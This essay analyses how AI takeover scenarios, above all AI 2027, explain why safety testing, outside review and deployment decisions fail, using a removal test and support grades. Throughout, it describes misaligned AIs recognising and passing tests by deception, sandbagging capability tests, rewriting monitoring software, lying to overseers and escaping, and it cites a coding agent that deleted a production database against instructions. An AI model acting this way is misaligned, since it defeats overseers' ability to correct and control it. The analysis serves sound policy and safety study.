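# How AI takeover scenarios explain skipped safety testing and review

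## Takeover scenarios, safety gates and how to judge a story's explanation

An AI takeover scenario is a published account of how AI systems come to hold decisive power against human wishes. Some give dates month by month, others have no dates, and a few are closer to an argument than to a story. Companies that build advanced AI test their systems, outsiders sometimes check them, and somebody has to approve their use. In most scenarios, the dangerous system must get past all of these steps for a takeover to happen, and the author should explain why it did. Some authors give a reason, such as a rival company that is about to catch up or a war that has started, but others give none.

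The reason a story gives for the failure of safety testing matters because readers draw policy conclusions from it. If testing fails because developers are racing a competitor, slowing the race looks like the remedy. But that achieves little if the system would have fooled the testers anyway, unless someone also builds better tests.

### Why people write them

AI takeover scenarios have roots in fiction. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a people destroys its machines for fear that they will overtake humanity. The machines never take control in the book, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), but Alan Turing cited it when he raised that prospect in a piece published after his death. A novel like Butler's can warn readers about a danger even if it doesn't predict that the danger will occur.

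Forecasters want predictions they can check. *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI* proposes writing down specific events for the coming months and years, seeing which come true, and adjusting the method. It credits a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like*, with predicting chatbots and models that reason step by step. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, later published AI 2027, which it calls a descriptive forecast.

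*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions about AI, so strategists do better to test a plan against several plausible futures. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers officials five such futures, attaches no likelihoods to them and labels them "not predictions". It also leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government so that officials can try out their own. If no British regulator stops anything in these futures, that reflects the report's design and is not evidence of how British regulators would behave. A forecast would need to justify the same omission.

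### What it means to lose control

Definitions of loss of control vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The Code of Practice accompanying the European Union's AI Act uses a broader definition, under which humans lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

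Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared these definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written for the safety organisation Apollo Research. They argue that, by the European definition, loss of control may already be happening, and give the example of a coding system that wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. They also found that an earlier wording of the Safety Report, "no clear path to regaining control", left it unclear whether the definition covered cases where control could be regained only at ruinous cost. The 2026 wording includes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly".

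Their own proposal has three degrees. A deviation is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps with great effort and expense. Strict loss of control is permanent and of the highest severity, with human extinction as the standard example. Takeover stories fall towards the severe end, though they need not involve extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint, in which people survive, possibly in comfort, but have no realistic way to regain influence over where civilisation goes.

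For reading stories, loss of control can be defined simply as a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. In a takeover, AI systems also hold the decisive power. Loss of control can be active, where a system works to undermine its overseers, or passive, where people hand over so many decisions that their control wears away. Bengio and colleagues set the passive kind aside in their chapter on loss of control, but it must be included here because in such cases there may never have been a safety test to skip.

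### The gates

A safety gate is a test, outside review or formal decision that a system must clear before anyone trains it further, uses it or releases it.

In internal testing, the developer's own staff measure what the model can do, look for dangerous skills, and attack it on purpose to find weaknesses, which is known as red-teaming. Outside review brings in people who do not answer to the developer, such as auditors or a government institute. The third step is the decision to deploy or release the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the rules for whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available "deployment decision protocols". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate" in which the three steps happen in sequence. The company tests and shares its results, independent bodies gradually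 take on tests of their own, and a regulator could eventually withhold permission or demand more work. Some of the testing could happen during training.

Actual practice is looser than that. Many developers have published safety frameworks with their own conditions, but Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. So it is realistic for a story to let a company approve its own system.

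A safety check at public release can come too late, or never happen, if an AI system does its damage during internal deployment. Internal deployment is the use of a system inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development, when the system is not yet doing any work. They describe how much more freedom a system can have when it is used internally. Staff often use versions that comply with any request, and the system may read the company's code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them.

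The law has covered companies' internal use of AI systems unevenly. According to Kwon and Casper, as of January 2026, a proposed US federal act would allow enforcement only after a company released a system externally. California's law covers internal use but leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined. They think the EU's AI Act probably covers internal use, except for systems that exist solely for scientific research, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls the matter an open question.

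### Four ways a gate fails

| Failure | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Waived | Someone sets the gate aside | The chief executive calls off the last week of tests to keep a launch date. |
| Narrowed | The definition of the gate leaves this system or this use outside it | The review covers "products", and the lawyers decide that a tool for staff is not a product. |
| Passed | The dangerous system gets through | The model recognises the test and behaves itself until the testers have gone home. |
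| Absent | The gate never existed | A thousand firms each hand one more decision to software, and nobody has the job of checking the total. |

A gate counts as passed if testers ran the test on the system and it got through, even if the system cheated or the testers measured the wrong thing. Narrowing happens earlier, when someone decides what the gate applies to. One system can also face several gates and get by each differently.

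"Passed" differs from the other explanations because it doesn't require haste, greed or panic. It requires a system capable enough to get through a test that is too weak to stop it. This has some experimental support. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. An author who uses this explanation may not need any outside pressure in the plot.

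### Five devices

A device is the event or pressure that an author uses to explain why a gate did not stop the system.

The simplest explanation for skipped safety checks is a rival's breakthrough. Developers learn that a competitor has an equally strong system, or soon will, and they see every week of testing as a week lost to that competitor. Open war creates similar pressure with higher stakes, since a government that fears defeat may want the system in use at once and may have the power to overrule anyone who objects. An economic shock can make a company or a state desperate for whatever the system might earn, or take away the money for checking it.

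An AI-caused incident is harder to use well. Harm from an AI ought to make people more careful, and safety researchers speak of a "warning shot" when a limited harm could alert people to a larger danger. The author therefore has to explain why the alarm led to less checking, or to checks on the wrong thing. The AI Futures Project puts an incident of this kind, under the heading "A Fatal Warning Shot", into *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*

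Under gradual race pressure, each company cuts its precautions a little because the others are cutting theirs, without any single event causing the change. Bengio and colleagues describe the mechanism in general terms, saying that those who deploy AI may face pressure to invest less in safeguards when safeguards are expensive or slow to develop. Race pressure also tends to be present in stories that use one of the other devices. For example, a rival's breakthrough frightens a company only if the company already thinks it is in a race.

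### Two questions for every story

The first question is how much of the outcome depends on the device, which is its plot weight. To apply the removal test, a reader imagines the story without the device but otherwise unchanged, and asks whether the gate would still have failed. The outcome depends on the device if the gate would have held without it. Otherwise the device is incidental, however many pages the author spends on it.

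The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* concedes that scenarios do not make clear which of their details are "load-bearing". It recommends asking "what if?" questions about a scenario. The removal test is one such question, asked the same way every time.

The other question is how well the author supports the explanation. There are three grades:

- Asserted: the author states that the gate failed and moves on, perhaps naming a cause.
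- Argued: a character gives a reason.
- Shown: the reader learns who decided, on what evidence and against which alternatives.

Researchers who work with invented harms have developed similar standards. The rubric in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) favours stories that trace what the AI did, how people acted on it and what harm resulted, and marks down those that "hand-wave the harm mechanism". *Dark Speculation* (2025) is stricter. It formally defines a catastrophic AI narrative as one that, among other conditions, includes every relevant intermediate event. Almost no readable story could meet that condition. The grades above require less detail, and only about the safety gate.

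Here is a short invented story to try both questions on.

> Halden, an AI company, finishes a system called Orrery that can do AI research. Company rules require three weeks of tests before staff may put a new system to work. On the fourth day, Halden learns that a competitor has an equally strong system. "Three weeks is our whole lead," the research director tells the board, and the board lets Orrery start work that night. The testers continue while Orrery works. It passes every test because it can tell a test from real work. Within a year it runs the company's computers and nobody can switch it off.

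The gate is an internal test before internal deployment, and the board waives it because of a rival's breakthrough. Without that news, the testers would get their full three weeks, but Orrery would still pass because it can recognise a test. Staff would put it to work seventeen days later than in the original, and the year would end the same way. The rival has almost no effect on the plot, although it gets the only line of dialogue in the story.

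With one detail changed, the testers do catch Orrery cheating in the third week, but by then it has spent a fortnight at work and has rewritten the software that monitors it. Without the news, they would have caught it before it started work. The news is worded the same in both versions, but only in this one does it determine the ending. A list of which scenarios mention a race is therefore a poor guide to which of them need one.

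The board's waiver counts as argued for support, because the research director gives a reason for it. It would count as asserted if the author had written only that Halden cut its tests short under competitive pressure. To count as shown, the scene would need to include what the first four days of testing found, how each person voted, and whether anyone suggested keeping Orrery on an isolated machine for the other seventeen days and why that idea was rejected. Each explanation is graded separately. Orrery's talent for spotting tests is asserted, because it gets only half a sentence, though everything in the original version depends on it. Outside review is absent, because nobody outside Halden appears, and the author does not explain why.

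In "Take-Off", the most extreme of the Government Office for Science futures, the leading system has acquired goals of its own, but "concerns are dismissed due to race pressures and the system's deception". The summary asserts this explanation without identifying who dismissed the concerns or what those people had seen. It also names two causes. If either would have been enough, removing only one from the story changes nothing, and a reader who tests them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Removing each separately and then both together avoids this mistake. Where the author has not said enough to predict what would follow, the result of the test is "unclear".

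### Which texts, and how far the grades reach

The comparison includes published texts in which AI systems take power or escape control, provided they describe enough of the sequence to show whether a safety gate exists. Stix and colleagues used similar criteria for the *Playbook*. They reviewed 130 works and counted a passage as a scenario only if it narrated in detail the events leading to the outcome, or gave a highly detailed argument for how an AI could cause it. That left 40 scenarios of loss of control, only 12 of which had an outcome concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. That last filter depends on how the story ends, but the events before the ending matter more here, because a story with a vague ending can still be precise about a skipped test.

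This report includes two kinds of text that the *Playbook* would have excluded or passed over. The first is stories of gradual disempowerment, which the *Playbook* left out as too uncertain. The second is foresight reports and crisis scenarios about war or economic collapse, which are useful because they describe how people make decisions under pressure, even if no takeover follows. The sample is not random and leans towards long, much-discussed texts, so a count of how many use a given device would not describe the genre as a whole.

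Both the plot weights and the grades of support are a reader's judgements. Careful readers can disagree about them, especially when the removal test requires guessing what a character would have done in calmer circumstances.

A low grade also does not make a story implausible. People often make consequential decisions without recording their reasons, and an author may leave out a step that could easily happen. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes a similar point about experiments: its finding of weak plausibility reflects the immaturity of the science of testing and does not mean that the risk is low. A high grade at one step does not carry over to the next. For example, a convincing boardroom scene does not explain why nobody could later switch the system off. Sienicki and Sienicki write that the initial failure, its spread,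 the failure of a barrier and the loss of any way to recover "each require their own explanation".

Vivid detail can make a scenario seem more likely without being evidence for it. The AI Futures Project warns of this in its own work, citing the simulation heuristic, people's tendency to rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) adds anchoring, in which a first estimate distorts all later ones, and considers it more likely when planners rely on a single scenario. Every added detail is one more thing that has to come true, so a detailed version of a story can never be more probable than its bare outline. An author can earn the grade "shown" for a decision that no real board would take. Judging whether real boards would take it requires other evidence, such as role-play exercises, mathematical models of races and recorded decisions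 by companies and governments.

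## AI 2027: a rival two months behind

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 to the end of the decade. OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, and uses each one to help develop the next. Its main competitor is DeepCent, a fictional state-backed Chinese company. By September 2027 OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning its aims differ from those the company tried to give it, and it is working against the company. In October the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a replacement that people can monitor, and a small group of executives and officials ends up in charge of it.

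The plot of *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The year in the title was the authors' single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, but their median estimates were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added to the web version in November 2025.

The characters keep returning to the rival gap, the time by which the nearest competitor trails the leading project. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and by August the gap is two months. By September, OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much each week as human researchers alone would manage in a year, so even a two-month gap amounts to eight or nine years of progress at the human pace.

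### The gates in order

In the race ending, OpenBrain's systems meet nine safety gates that are distinct enough to classify.

| When | Gate | Failure | Support | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Permission to use Agent-2 inside the company | Absent | Asserted | None |
| April 2027 | Alignment tests of Agent-3 | Passed | Argued | Current methods seem to work, and doubters must prove otherwise |
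| May 2027 | Review by the British government's AI institute | Narrowed | Asserted | "Deployment" means external deployment |
| July 2027 | Outside tests of Agent-3-mini | Waived | Asserted | The model resists misuse on the company's own servers |
| September 2027 | Safety team's request to suspend Agent-4 | Waived | Argued | The evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind |
| October 2027 | Oversight Committee's vote on Agent-4 | Waived | Argued | The same two reasons |
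| November 2027 | Internal deployment of Agent-5 | Passed | Asserted | None, only "some debate" |
| Mid-2028 | Written safety argument for releasing Agent-5 | Narrowed | Asserted | The model refuses malicious requests |
| 2028 | Ordinary regulation in special economic zones | Waived | Asserted | A faster military build-up against China |

China is a reason in three of the nine rows.

OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, and the company decides not to release it. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the word "responsibly" in quotation marks when they describe this decision, and add that management wanted Agent-2 for its own research anyway. No rule governs that internal use, so by March thousands of copies are doing research. A footnote points out the irony that safety researchers had worried for years about this kind of internal use, and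 OpenBrain uses their worry as a reason to tell the public nothing.

About 250 people officially know what Agent-2 can do. Of these, 200 are at OpenBrain, including ten who work on alignment, and 50 are in government. OpenBrain briefs several agencies in February, including the US AI Safety Institute. The officials are mostly interested in how well Agent-2 hacks. The President considers options up to nationalising the company and settles for tighter security. No one in the scene discusses whether OpenBrain should be using the system at all.

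OpenBrain puts Agent-3 to work before the tests have finished. It has 200,000 copies writing code in March, and the April chapter describes the safety team's attempt to align the system. After months of testing, the team can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or just better at lying. A note in the web version of *AI 2027* says the company plans to align Agent-3, check that this worked, and then use it to align its successor. The first step partly succeeds and the check is inconclusive, yet the third step is "therefore underway". The word "therefore" shows that OpenBrain has counted an inconclusive check as a pass.

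OpenBrain's general attitude is that its techniques seem to work well enough, so the burden of proof falls on "any naysayers". This barely counts as argued, because AI 2027 attributes the words to no particular person. Nobody mentions China. The tests would have been just as inconclusive without DeepCent, and it is unclear whether a company under less pressure would have insisted on a clear result. By August, OpenBrain is assuring the President that its systems are extensively tested and fully obedient.

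AI 2027 gives the British institute a single sentence. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the institute before deployment, but "defined deployment to only include external deployment", so nobody in London knows about Agent-3. AI 2027 doesn't say who chose the wording or whether anyone in London objected to it. The loophole is believable, because Kwon and Casper found that real laws treat internal use just as unevenly. Nothing connects the wording with China, so the rival plays no part in this episode. It is unclear how much the institute could have changed, because OpenBrain had promised it a look at the models but no power to stop them.

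The Chinese theft weakens OpenBrain's internal checks through personnel changes rather than haste. After the theft, the company's Pentagon contract requires security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might talk to outsiders. That leaves fewer people inside the company to object later. Scenarios more often use a foreign rival to create time pressure, and AI 2027 covers this other effect in half a sentence.

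The most blatant failure in the story is the release of Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3. In July several American competitors release systems nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January, and lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini after outside evaluators have had it for one week. In preliminary tests, they find it extremely dangerous because, after some further training, it gives amateurs alarmingly good help with biological weapons. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation.

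OpenBrain releases the model anyway. The narrator reassures the reader that it is very hard to trick into misbehaving while it runs on OpenBrain's servers. But Chinese spies had stolen Agent-2's weights from OpenBrain five months earlier, although officials think security has improved since. AI 2027 doesn't show anyone deciding to release the model. This could also count as a case where there was no gate, since nobody had promised to hold back the release if the evaluators found a problem.

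The release of Agent-3-mini barely affects the takeover, because the model never threatens anyone's control. Without the release, Agent-4 would still arrive in September. If anything, the release adds to the public hostility that later pushes the White House into supervising the company. American competitors prompt the release, so DeepCent doesn't explain it either.

### One committee, two votes

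By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing OpenBrain's research, and the safety team has found several signs that the system is working against the company. Each sign could be innocent, but together they worry the team enough to circulate a memo. In tense meetings, the team asks management to suspend Agent-4, run more tests, and go back to Agent-3 to design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. Management is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind, so Agent-4 keeps working. This is the first time in the story that anyone gives China as a reason for skipping a safety check.

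The memo exists only because someone caught Agent-4. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "very plausible" that nobody would have. There would then have been no memo to argue about, and Agent-4 would have passed whatever tests it met, whether DeepCent was two months behind or two years. So the rival makes no difference to the plot in a version of the story they consider quite likely.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee through which company leaders and government employees jointly manage OpenBrain. The committee appears to have ten members, based on its vote counts.

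The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of an AI takeover. Less worried researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is still two months behind. They say a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, both of which they consider unlikely. A note in the web version of *AI 2027* adds their argument that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm under monitoring in a secure data centre. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed with more safety training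 and better monitoring.

The committee then votes 6–4, either to continue using Agent-4, which leads to the race ending, or to slow down and reassess, which leads to the slowdown ending. Everything before the vote, including the evidence and the two-month gap, is the same in both endings. Two of the six members who voted to continue would have to switch sides to reverse the result.

A rival two months behind is therefore not enough to make the committee continue, because in the other ending the same committee faces the same rival and votes to stop. The vote in the race ending may still depend on the rival, though. If DeepCent didn't exist and everything else stayed the same, the executives could still say that the evidence was inconclusive, and the chief executive would still have his compromise. But the nearest competitors would be American companies roughly six months behind, and the US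 government could order them to stop without a treaty or an air strike. Four members wanted to stop even with DeepCent two months behind, and two more would very likely join them once the main argument for continuing was gone.

The vote was so close, though, that any factor that shifted two votes would have changed the result, and the rival was one of several such factors. The chief executive's compromise let hesitant members vote to continue without seeming to ignore the warning. The White House had considered replacing him with someone it trusted, but backed off after employees protested. A different chief executive and one more cautious official might have been enough to change the result.

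The reason given for the slowdown also fails to explain why the two endings differ. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the committee slows down because of "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment. But both are present before the story splits, when the leak and the subpoenas have happened and the researchers have given their briefing, so they are also present in the race ending, where the committee carries on. The pressure may well explain why there was a close vote at all, since without the leak the White House might never have created the committee.

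The two endings differ because of how two people weighed the same considerations, and AI 2027 doesn't identify those people. If they were officials with an election coming, public pressure is a good explanation for their votes. If they were engineers who had read the memo, fear of misalignment is a better one. The vote therefore counts as argued but not shown, even though the debate before it is the fullest account of a safety decision in the story.

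The debate also leaves out a plan that the White House had drawn up in August in case America's lead came under threat. Under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, the government would take over the data centres of the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power would rise from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10%. In October the executives tell the committee that only sabotage or a treaty could save the lead after a slowdown. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the August plan in November. DeepCent still catches up by December, as the executives feared, but OpenBrain now has five times its computing power and slowly pulls ahead again. The story doesn't explain why the plan is missing from the October debate. Perhaps nobody told the committee about it, or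 perhaps the executives preferred not to share a company with their competitors.

The 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* is not an estimate of odds. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation. They then returned to the same branching point and wrote the ending they thought would most likely leave humans in control. The second vote has the result that ending requires. They think slowing down was the better choice, but they don't endorse many of the other choices in either branch. Still, the near-identical votes suggest that they don't believe a two-month gap settles the question by itself.

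The committee's decision on whether to slow down strongly affects the outcome, unlike the outside tests in July. When the committee chooses to slow down, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five. They soon catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies, and OpenBrain shuts it down. In AI 2027, more time and more people would have been enough to stop Agent-4.

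### "Why stop when we are winning?"

A month after the vote to continue, the rival has fallen three months behind. China is desperate for a mutual slowdown. The General Secretary understands that a superior American AI could bring down the Chinese government, and Chinese safety researchers have made a case for misalignment that frightens him. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public wants to negotiate, but when OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", he nods.

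In October OpenBrain couldn't stop because DeepCent was too close, and in November it won't stop because DeepCent is falling behind. If a small gap and a growing gap both lead to the same decision, the size of the gap doesn't drive the decision. In the October argument, a treaty was also dismissed as too unlikely to consider, but now the other side is proposing one on generous terms.

Chinese diplomats had made overtures about arms control as early as August, but American officials did not pursue them because they preferred to widen the lead. In October, the same month the executives called a treaty unlikely, China was among the countries demanding a pause. It is reasonable to distrust such offers, because the losing side always has the most to gain from a pause and might cheat. Talks also fail in the slowdown ending, where neither government wants to look as if it is giving in and neither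 trusts the technical means of checking on the other. In the race ending, nobody raises verification, and the President agrees with a slogan.

The refusal counts as argued, although the argument is poor. The removal test gives two answers, depending on what a reader removes. If DeepCent stays in the race but stops being a danger, the President's decision doesn't change, and the story comes close to showing this when China offers to stop. If DeepCent disappears altogether, there is nobody left to beat and "winning" means nothing. So the decision requires a rival the President hopes to defeat, but not one that is about to overtake him. A policy that made Americans feel more secure in their lead would not have changed his decision, because he already felt secure.

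### Agent-5 and the later gates

OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 inside the company in November, "after some debate on alignment and control issues". AI 2027 gives no other account of the decision, such as who took part or whether anyone proposed a delay. It explains this decision less fully than the one about Agent-4's fate, which involved a committee and a divided vote, even though the decision about Agent-5 was more important. Agent-5 is far more capable than Agent-4, and people could still have switched it off at this point. AI 2027 names December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control.

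AI 2027 does explain why the committee then gives Agent-5 more and more freedom. The committee had already decided "months ago" that things were probably fine, nothing bad had happened since, and China was only a few months behind. The vote was in October and this chapter is set in November, so "months ago" overstates the gap. China comes last of the three reasons, and the first two would probably have sufficed. The rival mattered in the October vote, but the committee's later leniency follows mostly from that vote itself. The members had accepted inconclusive evidence about Agent-4, so they would have to admit a mistake to be stricter with Agent-5. Agent-5 also controls most of what they see by now, so removing DeepCent from the story at this point would change little.

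By mid-2028 OpenBrain wants to release Agent-5 to the public. It relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The case demonstrates that Agent-5 will always refuse malicious requests from bad actors, and Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a footnote, "This one is actually true!" But it covers only misuse by people, not the possibility that Agent-5 has aims of its own. OpenBrain has again narrowed what its safety review covers, as it did when it defined deployment. A better safety case would have come too late, because Agent-5 already has nearly complete autonomy and advises most of the government. Another footnote sketches an exchange, with no mention of China, between a sceptic who objects that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases and a believer who finds the sceptic tiresome.

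Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese systems persuade Beijing of the same thing about America. To arm faster, both governments set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and "red tape is waived". AI 2027 doesn't specify which rules the governments waive or which agency gives them up. The rivalry speeds up construction, but this time the AIs are creating the fear, and humans have already lost control. In the slowdown ending, governments also create such zones without the usual red tape, and humanity survives.

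The slowdown ending contains another case where skipping safety review does no harm. In April 2028 OpenBrain has built Safer-4, a superintelligence, and people disagree about whether it is aligned. AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the safety case. Some of the alignment team beg for more time, knowing that they won't be able to correct a mistake. OpenBrain goes ahead anyway. AI 2027 explains that "there is no more time", because DeepCent is close behind and "the US must prevail".

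This is the same argument made in October, and people who rejected it six months earlier now accept it. No disaster follows because Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, which another month of testing would presumably have confirmed. The rival explains why OpenBrain hurried but does not affect the ending. Caution does not fully explain why America was saved in this branch, since America stopped being cautious before the story ended.

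DeepCent suffers more from its competitor than OpenBrain does. In January 2028 its staff suspect that their own system is misaligned in the way Agent-4 was, but they see no way to slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese leadership gives in to wishful thinking and orders a quick method that looks promising to everyone present. The method fails, and the resulting system later betrays the Chinese government. The removal test gives a fairly clear answer here. A rival ahead, rather than one behind, explains the skipped work, because DeepCent's staff already suspected the problem and lacked only the time to act on it.

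### War plans and a booming economy

War is a threat throughout *AI 2027*, but both endings reach a treaty before anyone fights. After the theft of Agent-2, the President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both sides move forces around Taiwan. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres. Chinese hawks want action against Taiwan, whose factories make most of America's AI chips. In the slowdown ending, China considers war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. Nobody suspends a safety test because of an attack, but fear of a future war helps to explain the economic zones and the military's willingness to take people out of its decisions. That fear is therefore part of the race rather than a separate explanation for skipped testing.

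The economy is no excuse for skipping safety checks either. The stock market rises 30% in 2026. By October 2027 AI is doing a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, yet unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. OpenBrain is never short of money for testing. Worry about jobs leads to more checks, since it is one of the reasons the White House sets up the Oversight Committee. Later, prosperity makes people less careful. By the end of 2027 the disasters that critics predicted haven't happened, and the public has stopped listening to the critics.

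### Critics and replies

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the race ending as the one in which everybody dies because America puts beating China above human safety. His explanation fits the November refusal well, but it fits the October vote less well because four of the ten members put safety first when the same rival was two months behind.

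In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but written in his own name, Max Harms calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". He considers something like the Oversight Committee plausible, and agrees that leaders under pressure would easily persuade themselves that their fixes had worked. But he doubts that leaders would take misalignment seriously enough to stop. He expects that people used to managing other people would conclude that they needed better oversight, and wouldn't see that they needed to build a different kind of system. He doesn't hold this view firmly, and allows that more technically minded advisers might change the outcome.

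If he is right, the four votes against Agent-4 in the race ending are surprising, and six would be far more surprising. DeepCent would also matter less to the plot, because a committee that didn't believe in the danger would have kept Agent-4 running even without a rival.

In the story, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. People answering that question can name anything from inflation to immigration, and a footnote to the slowdown ending explains that 20% is enough to put AI at the top of the list for the first time. Harms is also unimpressed by this public pressure, because he thinks the figure means that the great majority still don't take AI seriously, but AI's place at the top of the list makes his objection weaker than it looks.

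On the rival his complaint is that it is too far away. He thinks it "very wrong" to imagine one leading company with competitors three or more months behind, when the main American developers are so close together and researchers move between them. He expects competitors less than two months behind OpenBrain early in 2027, and wouldn't be surprised to see China level or ahead by August. (How large the gap between the two countries really is belongs with the evidence on actual decisions.)

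A closer rival's effect on the committee would depend on its country. An American rival two weeks behind gives OpenBrain's managers a stronger reason to hurry, but the government can restrain every American company at once, so a committee with authority over the whole industry could stop more easily than one facing China. A Chinese rival that was level with OpenBrain would be harder to deal with. If a Chinese rival was ahead, the executives' current argument would no longer work, because OpenBrain would have no lead to sacrifice, but they would surely find another argument.

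*AI 2027* does allow for some of this, placing the other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain at the start. Harms acknowledges that its authors expect the gaps to widen as the leader's better systems speed up its research. The disagreement is about whether an early lead grows in this way or shrinks as information leaks through gossip, spying and resignations.

*AI 2027 Response* raises a related objection, that a contest between OpenBrain and DeepCent overlooks large American companies with political influence of their own. Those companies would make nationalisation difficult. This is a bigger problem for the slowdown ending, which needs the President to close the AI projects of five competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. In a footnote about the August plan, *AI 2027* admits that resistance from the chief executives would create "a huge political and legal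 nightmare", and suggests that the government could win them over by including them. In the slowdown ending, the executives conveniently get seats in the new leadership and don't sue.

One of Harms's objections is that the vote would be irrelevant. He thinks Agent-4 would have foreseen the committee and escaped from the company's data centres before it met, so a decision to stop using it inside OpenBrain would come too late. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues had judged an escape possible but not the most likely course, because the system would lose more if it were discovered than it stood to gain. They added that they could be wrong.

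Harms did not believe that AI would be the administration's second priority by February 2027. In the LessWrong comments under *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an *AI 2027* author replied that the claim did cover the whole administration, not just the Pentagon, and asked why he doubted it once AI systems could hack as well as the best humans. Harms answered that governments attend to whatever is in the news, whether or not it is the most important thing. If the committee's officials are like this, they might vote to slow down in the week of the *New York Times* story and lose interest a month later, a less flattering explanation of the slowdown than the one in *AI 2027*.

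The authors concede that they never offered the slowdown as a recommendation and that they started from a situation they regarded as already bad. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that their next large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation and not a prediction. It is deliberately optimistic about the government, which does what the authors advise.

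## Variants of AI 2027: harm caused by an AI as the turning point

*AI 2027* contains no warning shot, which Max Harms considers a weakness. In his essay for MIRI, he calls the plot unrealistically smooth, though he thinks its authors knew that. He lists shocks that could happen in reality, such as tariffs on chips, a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, or a chief executive who turns out to be a criminal. He expects such shocks to slow AI down on balance, because firm regulation or a collapse of civilisation can delay it by more than a hardware breakthrough can speed it up.

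Other writers have since written variants of AI 2027 that add new shocks. Kokotajlo and colleagues encouraged this by promising prizes for the best alternative scenarios. The variants keep the fictional companies and much of the timeline but change a few assumptions, which helps readers see how much each assumption mattered. In several, the shock is harm caused by an AI.

*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that pauses, limits on deployment and mandatory oversight may become "discussable only after a concrete incident". But to stop a dangerous system, somebody also has to pass a rule, apply it to the right system, and keep applying it after the public loses interest.

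### Four deaths in intensive care

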